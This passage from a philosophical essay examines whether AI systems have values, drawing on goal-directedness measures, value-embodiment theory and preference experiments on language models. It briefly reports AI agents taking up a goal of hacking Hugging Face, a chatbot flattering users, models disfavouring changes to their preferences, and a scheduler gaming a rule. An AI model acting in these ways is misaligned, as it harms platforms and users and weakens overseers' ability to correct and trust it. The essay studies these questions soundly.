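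Their alternative measures how well a goal predicts behaviour. It starts from a utility function $U$ that represents the supposed goal. For each level of success that is possible, it imagines an agent that succeeds to that degree and is otherwise as random as it can be, because any further pattern in its choices would be something that the goal does not explain. This produces a range of imagined agents, from hopeless to perfect. The score of the actual behaviour, $\pi$, is the amount by which the best-fitting imagined agent predicts it better than pure chance:

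$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{*}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{*}(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness". Each $D$ is a decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available when the system makes it, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. The maximum is over the imagined agents $\pi^{*}$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is an average over what the system actually does. MEG is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.

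Suppose a mouse can see cheese on its left or its right, each equally often, and goes towards it 90 per cent of the time. The best-fitting imagined agent also goes towards the cheese 90 per cent of the time, so the score is:

$$0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1 - \ln 0.5 \approx -0.33 + 0.69 \approx 0.37$$

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0. In the paper's example, a mouse that goes the right way 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and improving to 90 per cent nearly doubles that score. Doubling the utility of the cheese does not change the score. The score therefore measures how reliably the mouse's choices fit the goal, but does not measure how much the cheese matters to the mouse.

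A mouse that goes away from the cheese 90 per cent of the time also scores 0.37, because reversing the hypothesis that it is after the cheese predicts its movements equally well. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark such cases. Without one, a system that consistently lies could score high for honesty.

The researchers also tested the measure on a program that crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. When only one square counted as the goal, the best possible behaviour scored 37.8. When any of three squares counted, the score fell to 16.8, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. They then used a neural network to search for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, and the score stayed above 30 throughout. The program always headed for the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour fitted the goal of reaching only those. We could describe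 a charity in the same way if its rules let it help anyone in the county but it only ever helped people in the county town.

These measures can disagree about a pure predictor. The score is always 0 for an outcome that a system cannot affect, so by that measure a program that forecasts rain has no goal concerning the weather. But it does affect whether its forecast is right. If it must announce either rain or a dry day, and always announces whichever is more likely, it gets the highest possible score for the goal of accuracy. It fails the test of adaptation, however. If announcing rain somehow began to keep the rain away, a predictor that had finished training would go on announcing it and would now be wrong. Its accuracy is not an accident, as the rock's fit is, because its training was sensitive to accuracy, but the finished predictor is not. The test of adaptation seems to give the better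 answer, since we want to know whether accuracy guides the predictor, not only whether it describes the results.

### The objection that any behaviour fits some goal

It is easy to write a utility function that a given system maximises. For example, a coin-sorter perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to its dropping each coin exactly where it does and 0 to everything else. We could write a similar function for a nervous twitch. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, drew attention to this problem in the essay *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. If every system maximises something, we learn nothing about a court or a chatbot by saying that it has values in this sense.

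MacDermott and colleagues accept that, if we allow enough utility functions, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible goal-directedness score with respect to its own actions. They therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very insightful. They conclude that any such measure must limit which goals count. One way is to consider only outcomes beyond the system's own actions, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. Another is to penalise complicated goals, which favours "get the cheese" over a list of every turn the mouse took.

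Another way to test a claim about a system's values is to check whether it predicts new cases. A utility function built from the thermostat's January record fits January perfectly but predicts nothing about February. The hypothesis that the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees does make a prediction about February and could turn out false, so its success is some evidence for it. But the hypothesis also has to do better than the alternatives, and "it turns the heating on below 20" predicts February equally well.

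Together these replies keep the view from being trivial, but someone must still decide which outcomes to consider. A researcher who recorded only how far the mouse ran, and left out the cheese, would give the mouse a misleadingly low score. MacDermott and colleagues recommend treating the score as evidence from a chosen set of variables, so a low score does not show that a system has no goals.

Goals also differ from values. We can easily predict a reluctant addict's evenings by assuming that he is after the drug, but in Gary Watson's sense he may not value it at all. A defender of the behavioural view should reply that we need to watch him for longer. He also flushes his supply down the sink and asks his sister to look after his money, which we could not have predicted by assuming that he only wanted the drug. His behaviour gives us enough evidence to distinguish what he values from what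 he craves. Nothing the thermostat does could support such a distinction, so we can attribute at most a goal to it.

### What behaviour leaves undecided

A woman who votes for a party that has promised to change the tax system may want lower taxes and believe the party will cut them, or want higher taxes and believe it will raise them. More generally, Levine states that the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of a goal and a model of the world, so nobody can recover both from behaviour alone without further assumptions. Mati Roy raises this worry about the cat classifier, which might have rich desires but reason too badly for its behaviour to show them.

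If we already know an agent's goal, we can learn a great deal about its beliefs from its behaviour. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about an agent that responds well to a wide range of changes in its environment. Suppose a doctor only wants to cure her patients, and a hidden condition determines which of two treatments works. We can vary how common the condition is, note when she switches treatments, and calculate how effective she thinks each treatment is, but only because we know her goal. For almost all problems the theorem covers, an agent who always responds in the best possible way reveals the whole causal structure relevant to her goal.

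Experiments can still rule out some pairings of belief and desire. When the thermostat's sensor ages and the room settles at 18 degrees, we could say that the thermostat now wants 18, or that it still wants 20 and falsely believes the room is at 20. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour until an engineer replaces the sensor. If the room then returns to 20, the second description is better, and the drift was in the thermostat's belief. McCarthy recommended this sort of diagnosis to programmers.

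It is also hard to tell ends from means by observing behaviour. Suppose a man's work affects his family's comfort only through the money he earns. MacDermott and colleagues prove that, in cases of this structure, behaviour will look at least as goal-directed towards the means as towards the end. We may be unable to tell from his work alone whether he loves his family or money. We could find out by seeing what he does when his family needs his time more than his wages, but an observer who never sees such a case will have to guess. Everyone may have to guess about a machine that has so far worked only where two goals coincide. If a delivery robot has only taken parcels to the right address, and every address had a red door, we can't tell from its record whether it would go to the right address or to a red door if the two differed.

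### Whether chatbots have beliefs and desires

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) examine both the internal workings of language models and their behaviour. They observe that nearly every theory of belief and desire appeals to some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models have internal representations of the world, but find the evidence about dispositions to act inconclusive.

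One of Goldstein and Levinstein's main examples is Othello-GPT, a language model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without any description of the rules or the board. Its makers trained other programs, called probes, to guess from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. A probe might pick up information that the model never uses, so researchers can also edit the internal activity, for example to turn a white square black, and check whether the model's next move changes to match. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude from such experiments that models' outputs depend on their representations.

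They also reject three common reasons for doubting that language models represent anything: that the models have only had text as input, that developers train them only to predict the next word, and that they rely on memorisation and shallow shortcuts. Othello-GPT is evidence against the last of these, because Othello has far too many possible positions for the model to have memorised them all.

A system could represent the world accurately without having any desires. Goldstein and Levinstein think the crucial question about a chatbot's desires is whether its outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They consider interpretationism, which is close to Dennett's approach, and representationalism, which requires internal states that work as beliefs and desires do. They think the way language models play games suggests the kind of rich planning that beliefs and desires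 make possible, but does not settle the question.

Caution about the games is reasonable, because a player's goal usually comes from the rules or from whoever set up the game. A chatbot that plays to win may later play to lose if somebody asks it to. A strong alternative to the explanation that it values winning is therefore that it does whatever the latest instructions suggest. The same alternative applies outside games. If a chatbot defends honesty when a user asks about it one way and dismisses it when she rewords the question, her wording would predict its answers better than any value of its own. Forced-choice experiments directly test whether a model's choices are stable by making it pick between outcomes repeatedly.

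Levine is more confident about AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, and thinks the intentional stance is increasingly useful for predicting them. When such an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. He also points to an incident in July 2026, when an AI agent suggested hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and hundreds of other agents took up the goal. These agents clearly pursued a goal that no human had given them. But on the behavioural view, it would count as something they valued only to the extent that it still predicted their behaviour once the suggestions changed.

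Goldstein and Levinstein also mention the possibility that language models are so unlike familiar minds that there is no definite fact about how our concepts of belief and desire apply to them. A defender of the behavioural view can accept this, since she already says something similar about the thermostat. Suppose the hypothesis that a chatbot values honesty and the hypothesis that it follows its instructions were equally simple, and predicted its behaviour equally well in every case anyone could try. She would say there was nothing left to discover about which was true.

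## The view that values can be built into things that want nothing

On the third view, a thing can have a value without wanting anything, as long as somebody built the value into it. Engineers put a speed bump outside a school to slow cars so that children can cross safely. On this view, the speed bump embodies safety even though it cannot care about children.

The view connects values with reasons more than with wants. If something is valuable, people have reason to respond favourably to it, for example by admiring, protecting or using it, and that reason must come from the thing itself. If Ana has promised a vase to her sister, she has a reason to keep it safe, but that reason comes from her promise rather than from the vase. She would have the same reason even if the vase were ugly.

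### Sea dikes and bread knives

Kroes and van de Poel (2014), in *Can technology embody values?*, set out conditions for an artefact to embody a value. Its designers must have designed it for that value, and using it must tend to promote the value because they designed it that way.

A sea dike meets the conditions. Its engineers wanted to protect people from flooding, and it keeps the water out because they made it high and strong enough. A natural ridge of the same height might keep a village just as dry, but it would not embody safety, because nobody designed it.

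A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody killing, because its makers designed it to cut bread. If an artefact embodied every possible use, it would embody far too much. A dagger made for murder would embody killing, even if its blade were the same as the bread knife's. The bread knife is also a less clear example of a good value than the dike. Miller reports in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* that Kroes and van de Poel consider a knife's function quite separate from the ends it can serve, whereas a dike's function of protecting people from floods is hardly distinguishable from keeping them safe.

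Designers' good intentions are not enough either. A pacemaker meant to help its patients does not embody well-being if bad design keeps it from helping them.

It is less clear what the account should imply about recurring side effects that nobody wanted. Suppose a website recommends videos that its users will enjoy and, in doing so, steadily shows them falsehoods. Its designers never intended this, so under the conditions above the website does not embody a disregard for truth. Some philosophers therefore drop the requirement about intentions and ask which actions an artefact makes more likely. That would cover the website, but they then need another way to avoid concluding that the bread knife embodies killing.

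Ibo van de Poel keeps the requirement but points out that design continues after release. Users can redesign an artefact without physically changing it, by finding a new use for it and teaching that use to others. When a harm keeps happening, the designers acquire a duty to design against it. Until they do, he would say that the website fails to embody respect for truth, not that it embodies the opposite. This seems too kind to a company that knows about the falsehoods and leaves them alone because they sell advertising, since the company has by then chosen the effect.

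### Intended, embodied and realised values

The account distinguishes the values designers intend, the values a thing embodies and the values its use realises. The bad pacemaker's designers intended it to promote well-being, but the device does not embody that value. A thing can also embody a value that its use fails to realise. If a self-driving car crashes in a freak storm, its journey was not safe, but one accident in exceptional conditions does not show that the car is unsafe.

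The same distinctions apply to rules. Dutch law requires drivers to keep to the right and fines those who don't. The rule embodies safety because the government adopted it to prevent collisions and it prevents them when people follow it. If most drivers ignored it, the rule would still embody safety, but the roads would be dangerous.

These distinctions help us decide what to repair. If a well-designed machine does harm because people misuse it, we can teach them to use it properly, but if it does harm even when they use it properly, we have to change the design. Sometimes the designers also have to change their aims, for example when a hiring program unexpectedly discriminates and they realise they should have designed it to be fair.

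A thermostat embodies the value of comfort until its ageing sensor lets the room get too cold. Its makers still intend it to keep the room comfortable, but it no longer does. A thing that wants nothing can therefore lose a value, and one meaning of "drift" could be this departure from purpose.

### AI systems that change after release

Van de Poel has extended the account to AI systems, which he defines as including more than software. In a hospital that uses AI to schedule operations, the system includes artefacts such as scanners, people such as nurses, and institutions, by which he means rules like the one that urgent cases come first. It also includes artificial agents, such as the scheduling program, and technical norms, which are rules in code that constrain those agents. The program is an agent only in the weak sense that it acts on its own and adapts to what happens. It need not rank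 any outcomes.

In van de Poel's account, a person such as a nurse has values and can build them into things, but it would be a category mistake to say that she embodies a value, because nobody designed her. An artificial agent such as the scheduling program can embody values, but he thinks it cannot build them into anything else because it has no intentions.

Few such systems have a single designer, so he relaxes the conditions. A system embodies a value if it promotes that value because of components that somebody designed to promote it. The other components need not embody the value, and the people in the system need not share it. A surgeon who doesn't care about patient safety can work in a system that embodies it, provided that the surgeon follows the system's rules.

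An artificial agent that adapts may stop serving the value its designers built in, and van de Poel says it then "disembodies" the value. For example, the scheduling program might learn that it can complete more operations by giving urgent patients' places to people with simple complaints. Adaptation can also help. In an epidemic, the program might protect urgent patients in a way its designers had not thought of. But in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, van de Poel holds that systems that learn for themselves are harder to control than traditional ones and more prone to unintended consequences.

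His remedy is for people to keep monitoring and redesigning such systems. He also suggests making some technical norms impossible for the system to change, and thinks values may sometimes be better placed in these norms than in the agents they constrain. But a fixed norm protects only what its wording covers. The scheduling program could obey a rule against postponing urgent operations by classifying fewer operations as urgent.

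### Values written into rules and measured

*Addressing the Value Alignment Problem through Online Institutions*, by Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues, describes a class of systems that are easier to check. In an online institution, people and programs interact only through an interface that enforces rules. The researchers count Uber and Amazon as examples, and elsewhere use an online ticket seller. At any moment, the institution's state is a finite set of observable facts, such as who holds which ticket and what they paid. Only actions and events that the institution recognises can change the state.

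Designers can build values into such a system in several ways. A ticket seller that wants to be fair to fans can decide which actions are possible, for instance by letting customers return tickets but not auction them. It can impose norms, such as a limit of four tickets per customer. It can also provide information that influences people's choices, such as the original price beside every resale offer.

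To measure whether the system is aligned with a value, the designers divide the value into goals and give each goal a function that scores every possible state. Each goal also has an "aspiration level", the lowest score that counts as satisfactory. They then combine the scores. Noriega and colleagues do not commit themselves to a formula, but a weighted average is a simple choice:

$$F(s) = w_1f_1(s) + w_2f_2(s) + \dots + w_nf_n(s)$$

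Here $s$ is the state, $f_i(s)$ is the score for goal $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. As an invented example, suppose that 90 per cent of tickets are sold at or below their original price, and that 60 per cent of the fans who ask for a ticket get one. With equal weights, the fairness score is 0.75. If the aspiration level for fairness as a whole is 0.7, the system passes. But if the second goal has its own aspiration level of 0.65, the system fails on that goal, and the average doesn't show it.

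People choose the goals and weights, and the measurement is objective once they have. If nobody makes it a goal that poorer fans can afford to come, excluding them will not lower the score. Noriega and colleagues assume that the owner, the builders and the users can agree on a common set of goals, but they also let each group judge the results by its own values, so fans and owners might score the same evening's sales differently.

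A high score also shows only that the value was realised, not that the rules were the cause. Sales may have been fair because the band was unpopular and nobody could resell a ticket at a profit. Noriega and colleagues partly address this by measuring how much each action raises or lowers the score for a goal, so that designers can encourage the helpful actions and discourage the others. To find out whether the limit of four tickets made sales fairer, the seller could compare similar concerts with and without it.

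### Pitt's objection that only people have values

The philosopher Joseph Pitt argues that technology is neutral and that only people have values. He defines a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates what they do. A dike doesn't endorse anything, so it has no values under this definition. He also thinks we can't find any values in a dike by examining it.

Pitt criticizes a famous claim about Robert Moses, who planned much of modern New York. Moses allegedly built the bridges over the Long Island parkways too low for buses so that Black New Yorkers, who often relied on public transport, could not reach the beaches. Historians dispute the story, but Pitt's objection would apply even if it were true. He asks where we could see the value on a blueprint of a bridge. The clearance and the depth of the roadbed are both numbers, and he sees no principled reason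 to call one a human value and not the other. He also notes that people see different values in the same object. A university's football stadium may mean prestige to its president and a professional career to its players.

Miller replies that we can learn which values went into a design from its history. Sometimes the designers write them down, as when the design documents for a computer game that teaches girls to program list gender equity among its aims. Otherwise we can ask why the artefact has its features. Miller proposes that an artefact embodies a value if it has physical features that it needs to perform some value-laden function effectively, and nothing else reasonably justifies those features. For example, high dividers on a city bench stop homeless people from lying down to sleep, and nobody needs the dividers in order to sit.

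The bench also shows how much the values built into an object depend on its history. Lower dividers might reasonably be justified as armrests that help old people stand up, so we would need to know why the council ordered them.

Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, agrees with Miller that technology can embody values, but thinks Pitt could answer these replies by accepting that a document expresses a value while denying that the steel and concrete do. According to Heyndels, the mistake is to treat an artefact as merely a physical object. We could not tell from a complete list of a hammer's physical properties whether it was a good hammer, because that depends on what a hammer is for. But we can discover what things are for. Biologists discovered that hearts are for pumping blood, which helps explain why animals have them. We can similarly discover that a bench has spikes to keep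 homeless people away. Once we know what an artefact is for, we can often identify the value behind it.

Heyndels also objects to Pitt's definition, arguing that a value such as fairness is what people endorse, not their act of endorsing it. Benches and dikes might therefore embody a value even though they cannot endorse anything.

Pitt also replies that all human decisions involve values, so it is trivial to say that decisions about technology do. Miller answers that artefacts last. If the story about Moses is true, his bridges kept buses off the parkways long after many people had rejected the attitudes behind them. A council can repeal an unjust rule much more quickly and cheaply than it can rebuild dozens of bridges.

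The neutrality thesis still has defenders, including Costa and Andrade (2024), but Heyndels's reply seems right, though limited. When we say that a dike embodies safety, we state a fact about its history and effects that we can investigate. Someone who thinks that values require preferences can accept this fact and still say that the dike serves a value held by the people responsible for it. This description is natural while those people are alive and still care. It is less natural for a bridge that goes on excluding people after everyone has stopped wanting it to, because the bridge then serves a value that no living person holds.

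### A network whose behaviour nobody specified

The account fits dikes and benches well because their designers decided on each important feature. A chatbot's developers choose what text it learns from and which answers training rewards, but nobody chooses the billions of numbers that result. So it may seem that nobody designed its behaviour and that it embodies no values.

People can build a value into a system without understanding how the system works inside. A breeder who wants gentle dogs can breed from the gentlest in each litter without knowing anything about genes, and his dogs will be gentle because he wanted them to be. Similarly, if developers reward honest answers and a chatbot becomes honest as a result, it is reasonable to say that they designed it for honesty. A pure predictor can embody accuracy in the same way, if its developers trained it to be accurate.

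Van de Poel holds, however, that programs that learn their values from their surroundings initially embody none, even if they can represent values and reason about them, and that they may learn bad values as easily as good ones. A chatbot probably belongs partly in this group, since it learns a great deal about honesty from ordinary writing before its developers reward it for being honest. The developers could test whether the rewards made the difference by training a copy without them and comparing the two.

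It is also harder to establish which values a chatbot embodies than it is for a dike. An engineer can explain how a dike's height keeps out the sea, but nobody can yet explain most of what a large network does in a comparable way. A published document that lists honesty among the developers' aims is good evidence of what they intended, but whether the chatbot embodies honesty depends on how it behaves when people use it properly. Proper use is hard to define for something that people consult about tax, grief and chess. A chatbot that answers a thousand test questions honestly may still lie to a user who asks whether her novel is good.

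Suppose the chatbot does lie to the novelist, because the people who rated its answers during training preferred compliments. If it flatters users reliably enough, the behavioural view may attribute to it a value such as pleasing people. On van de Poel's account, it merely fails to embody honesty, because nobody designed it to flatter. Now suppose the company discovers that the flattery keeps customers longer and decides to promote the chatbot as a supportive friend. The company has given it a new use, so on the same account it may begin to embody the value of pleasing people, even though its parameters haven't changed. The decision gives the next novelist it flatters a reason to blame the company, but doesn't help us predict what the chatbot will say to her.

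## Evidence on whether language models have preferences

If the chatbot that flattered the novelist prefers pleasing people to telling them the truth, we can expect it to flatter the next novelist too. Since early 2025, researchers have looked for such preferences by making language models choose between outcomes, rewording the questions, and checking whether a model's stated choices match what it does in other tasks. Their results are hard to interpret until we decide what "the model" refers to.

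### The network, the character and the conversation

When a chatbot says it prefers poetry to football, the preference might belong to the language model or to the character the model is playing, or it might last only as long as the conversation. The model is a trained network, a fixed set of numbers that turns a text into probabilities for the next word. The same network can run millions of conversations at once. In most of them it plays a character, such as a patient and well-informed assistant, but a user can ask it to play a different one. Each conversation starts afresh unless somebody supplies notes from earlier ones, and what the user writes can change what the character says later.

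Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds raised this problem in *Role play with large language models* (2023). In *Incoherent Values?* (2026), Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar summarise the view as saying that a model is a superposition of billions of possible characters, with no single stable identity. An actor who plays a murderer doesn't want anyone dead, and we can find out what he does want by talking to him after the show. We can't do this with a network, because whatever it writes next will also be in some character's voice.

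More recent research suggests that the characters may be more than superficial role play. Citing *The Assistant Axis* and *The Persona Selection Model* (both 2026) among other work, Ajayi and colleagues report that personas correspond to stable patterns inside the network, which connect many aspects of its behaviour. But they add that a character is more than superficial role play only if its values and preferences stay stable across situations and over time. Tests of consistency are therefore partly tests of whether there is a lasting character that could have preferences.

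When a language model acts as an agent, the priorities it shows also depend on the software around it. This software, called a "harness", lets the model use tools, such as a calendar or a file system, and feeds the results back to it. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides 394 simulated working environments and 4,335 tasks, each of which puts two values in conflict without naming either. An agent that handles complaints, for example, might have to choose between loyalty to a colleague and fairness to a customer. When the researchers gave four models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as tasks, the same model showed strikingly different priorities in the two formats. Its priorities also changed with the harness, and changed even more when the researchers supplied written "skills" that favoured one value.

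Dong and colleagues also offer a mathematical proof that an agent's values are not identical to those of its underlying model, but it adds little. It shows that the two sets of values match in every case only if the two ways of turning the network's output into results also match, and experiments are needed to determine whether they do.

The behavioural view can accommodate this variety because the network, the character and the network in its harness are different things to predict, so each may have values to a different degree. Someone who thinks that values require preferences has to find something that ranks outcomes and acts on the ranking. If a preference disappears when a company puts the same network in different software, the preference is unlikely to have belonged to the network alone. On the view that people can build values into things, it matters who designed which part. Someone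 who writes a skill that tells an agent to protect privacy may have built that value into the whole system, even if the network's developers never thought about privacy.

### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote short descriptions of 500 possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and showed them in pairs to 23 language models. They asked each model which state it would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent.

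They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they gave each outcome a range of utilities, in the shape of a bell curve, instead of a single number. The probability that the model chooses $x$ over $y$ is then:

$$\Phi(d), \quad \text{where } d = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}$$

Here $m_x$ and $v_x$ are the mean and variance of the bell curve for $x$, $m_y$ and $v_y$ are those for $y$, and $\Phi$ converts $d$ into a probability. As an invented example, suppose the parrot has a mean of 1 and another outcome has a mean of 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The fraction equals 1, so the model should choose the parrot about 84 per cent of the time. The better such utilities predict the model's choices, the closer those choices come to following a single ranking.

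The fit improved as models grew larger and more capable. Circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, became rarer. In the largest models, they appeared in less than 1 per cent of the sampled triples, compared with the quarter expected if every choice were made by coin toss. The larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its possible results, as the utility axioms require.

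The researchers also tested whether models value means for the ends they lead to. In 20 short scenarios, they specified how likely each of two starting points was to lead to a good or a bad result. Larger models increasingly ranked the starting points as if they valued them for their likely results. The pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, which suggests that the ranking draws on what the model has learned about the world.

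These results are good evidence that the largest models' answers follow a fairly consistent ranking. But a preference also has to guide what its holder does. Mazeika and colleagues partly tested this by asking models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility over 60 per cent of the time. That is impressive for free answers, but the models only said what they would do, and they still quite often named something else.

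It is also unclear whether the ranking reflects the model's own preferences or those of the people whose writing it learned from. A network trained on human writing has learned what people usually say they would prefer, and people's stated preferences rarely form cycles when the outcomes are as different as a pet parrot and a nuclear war. A model that predicted an average person's answers well enough would therefore produce few cycles even if it had no preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities, probably because they had learned from much of the same text. This finding is consistent with the models predicting people's answers, but also with their having acquired similar preferences from the same source.

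The researchers could also estimate an outcome's utility from the network's internal activity, with greater accuracy in larger models. This makes it less likely that the ranking exists only in the answers. But to conclude that the network uses that activity to choose, we would need to edit it and see whether the choices changed, as with Othello-GPT.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models more strongly disfavoured futures in which one of their firmer preferences had reversed. This resembles caring in Harry Frankfurt's sense, which involves wanting to go on wanting something. The researchers caution that the finding does not show that current models resist such changes.

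### Changing the question

The most notorious result in *Utility Engineering* was that GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the question format produced this result, because the model had no way to answer that the lives were equal. They had GPT-4o compare the same 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral midpoint, and it again favoured some over others. When they added "No preference" as a fifth option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

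Khan and colleagues conclude that the forced format largely constructs the preferences it seems to reveal. That may be right, but a truly indifferent chooser should not consistently favour one country, even when forced to choose. GPT-4o might have a weak preference that it expresses only when it has to pick. Its developers may also have trained it to disclaim any such preference, in which case its answer of "No preference" would reflect that training rather than how it ranks the countries. The experiment does undermine Mazeika and colleagues' inference that a larger model's decisiveness is a sign of more complete preferences, because people who have no preference between two options will also name one if they have to.

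Khan and colleagues found similar effects on more ordinary questions. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, sometimes reversing the order of the answers and sometimes asking for a number instead of words. These changes often moved the average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). But the researchers did not make the same changes for human respondents, whose answers also depend on format, so the comparison does not show how much less stable the models are than people.

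The researchers also tested the models less directly by asking them to judge pairs of cover letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before giving a rating significantly changed the results for three of the six pairs of values. So did changing the role in the prompt between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach.

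In a final experiment, the models had to answer as people from particular countries would. On average, their answers were 6.14 times as far from people's answers as people in different countries were from one another. An optimised prompt reduced this to 1.94 times. A network that could play every character equally easily should have done better, so some characters seem to be much easier for it to play than others.

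On the behavioural view, these results count against attributing values to the models, because the wording often predicts an answer better than any supposed value does. They are weaker evidence against the claim that the models have preferences, since people's preferences also change with the wording of a question, and a rough ranking is enough for having some. Khan and colleagues allow that models' preferences may be stable in narrower circumstances. The "No preference" answers may be the most informative for the view that people can build values into things. If OpenAI trained GPT-4o to treat human lives as equal, these answers are evidence that the training succeeded in one format, and the forced choices show that it failed in another.

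### Improving one option step by step

We may not learn much about new outcomes from a ranking of 500 fixed ones. Ajayi and colleagues therefore tested whether a model's preferences extend to better and worse versions of the same outcome. If a woman prefers a week in Lisbon to a new bicycle, she should also prefer a week there with good weather to the bicycle.

The researchers took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write a "ladder" of seven tiers for each, differing in a single feature. The original outcome was tier 4, with three worse versions below it and three better ones above. Human reviewers checked the ladders, and another model, GPT-5.5, tested whether the tiers were in a sensible order. The researchers kept 100 ladders and compared every tier with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each, switching the order of the options half the time.

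For one ladder and one comparison statement, this gives a curve of seven win rates. A coherent model should choose the ladder's outcome at least as often as the outcome improves:

$$p_1 \leq p_2 \leq p_3 \leq p_4 \leq p_5 \leq p_6 \leq p_7$$

Suppose the outcome is a new arthritis treatment that relieves more pain at each tier, and the comparison statement is that the local bus service improves. A model might choose the treatment at rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90. That curve would pass, but if the fifth rate were 0.45, it would fail because the model would choose a more effective treatment less often. Each model produces 3,000 such curves, and its score is the percentage that pass.

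The average score across all 16 configurations was only 59.5 per cent. But when the researchers asked models to compare two tiers of the same ladder directly, the models picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time. A model can therefore rank the stronger treatment above the weaker one and still be less likely to choose the stronger one over the buses.

The table gives scores for the GPT-5.4 family and for Claude Opus 4.6, with and without reasoning. A model using reasoning writes out its thinking before it answers. The last column gives the percentage of curves that showed a reliable trend across the tiers in a statistical test, including curves with dips.

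| Model | Reasoning | Curves that never fall | Curves with a reliable trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | off | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | on | 58.2% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | off | 54.1% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | on | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | off | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | on | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | off | 76.0% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | on | 80.1% | 58.0% |

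Reasoning raised the score at every size of GPT-5.4, and the smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it. Larger models did not consistently score higher, since Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. These results conflict with the claim that coherence emerges with scale, but they come mainly from one family of models, and developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones.

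The test is strict, because a single dip fails the whole curve. Chance probably explains few of the failures, because the researchers used settings that minimise randomness and the models mostly chose one option nearly every time. It could matter more where choices were evenly split. If a model's true rates at two neighbouring tiers were 0.50 and 0.55, chance would put them in the wrong order about three times in ten, assuming 20 independent trials for each. A better explanation for the failures is that some neighbouring tiers may have been too similar for the models to tell apart, which Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge.

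The test is lenient in one respect, because a flat curve also passes. A model that gave far more weight to buses than to arthritis would coherently produce a flat line at zero, but a model that ignored both options and always answered "A" would also pass, with a flat line at 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score but notably flat average curves, and reasoning made reliable trends rarer in all three sizes of GPT-5.4. Some of the improvement from reasoning may therefore come from curves that became flat rather than from curves that began to rise in the right order.

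Coherence also varied by subject. With reasoning, models averaged 89 per cent on ladders about life and species but only 39 per cent on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce real disagreement in their training text, since people argue more about freedom than about saving species. This is plausible but needs more evidence, because there were only four ladders about life and species and three about personal freedom.

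On the view that values require preferences, these results suggest that the models' rankings are much rougher than *Utility Engineering* implied, but they do not show that the models have no rankings. The lecturer also made mistakes with similar contracts, and we did not conclude that she valued nothing.

On the behavioural view, the results are better evidence of preferences than the title *Incoherent Values?* suggests. The researchers used 80 per cent of the comparisons on each ladder to predict the rest. Given one trial in which the model chose the ladder's outcome and another in which it didn't, their predictions gave the first a higher probability of that choice 91.8 per cent of the time. This fell to 66.4 per cent when they shuffled the tiers. So assuming that a model favours more of the feature helps predict choices that weren't used to make the predictions. The experiment is little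 evidence of whether anyone built the preferences in. GPT-5.4 might rank treatments for arthritis perfectly even if nobody designed it to care about them.

### Values and surface features

Consistent choices may reflect something other than the value we have in mind. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell a person's values apart from her more superficial preferences. For example, a model sees a user repeatedly choose an AI tool that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is fair and writes casually. It then has to predict whether she would choose a tool that avoids harm and writes casually or one that is fair and writes formally.

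Across nine models, the predictions followed the underlying value 30 per cent of the time and the surface feature the other 70 per cent. Giving the models more examples made almost no difference. Telling them to go by the underlying value raised the rate at which they followed it to 33 per cent, and asking them to reason first lowered it to 25 per cent.

Neither prediction is strictly a mistake, since the user's past choices fit a love of formality and a dislike of harm equally well. Ashkinaze and colleagues checked that people could recognise the values in the options, but those people already knew which value the user held, so we don't know how well a person would do at the models' task.

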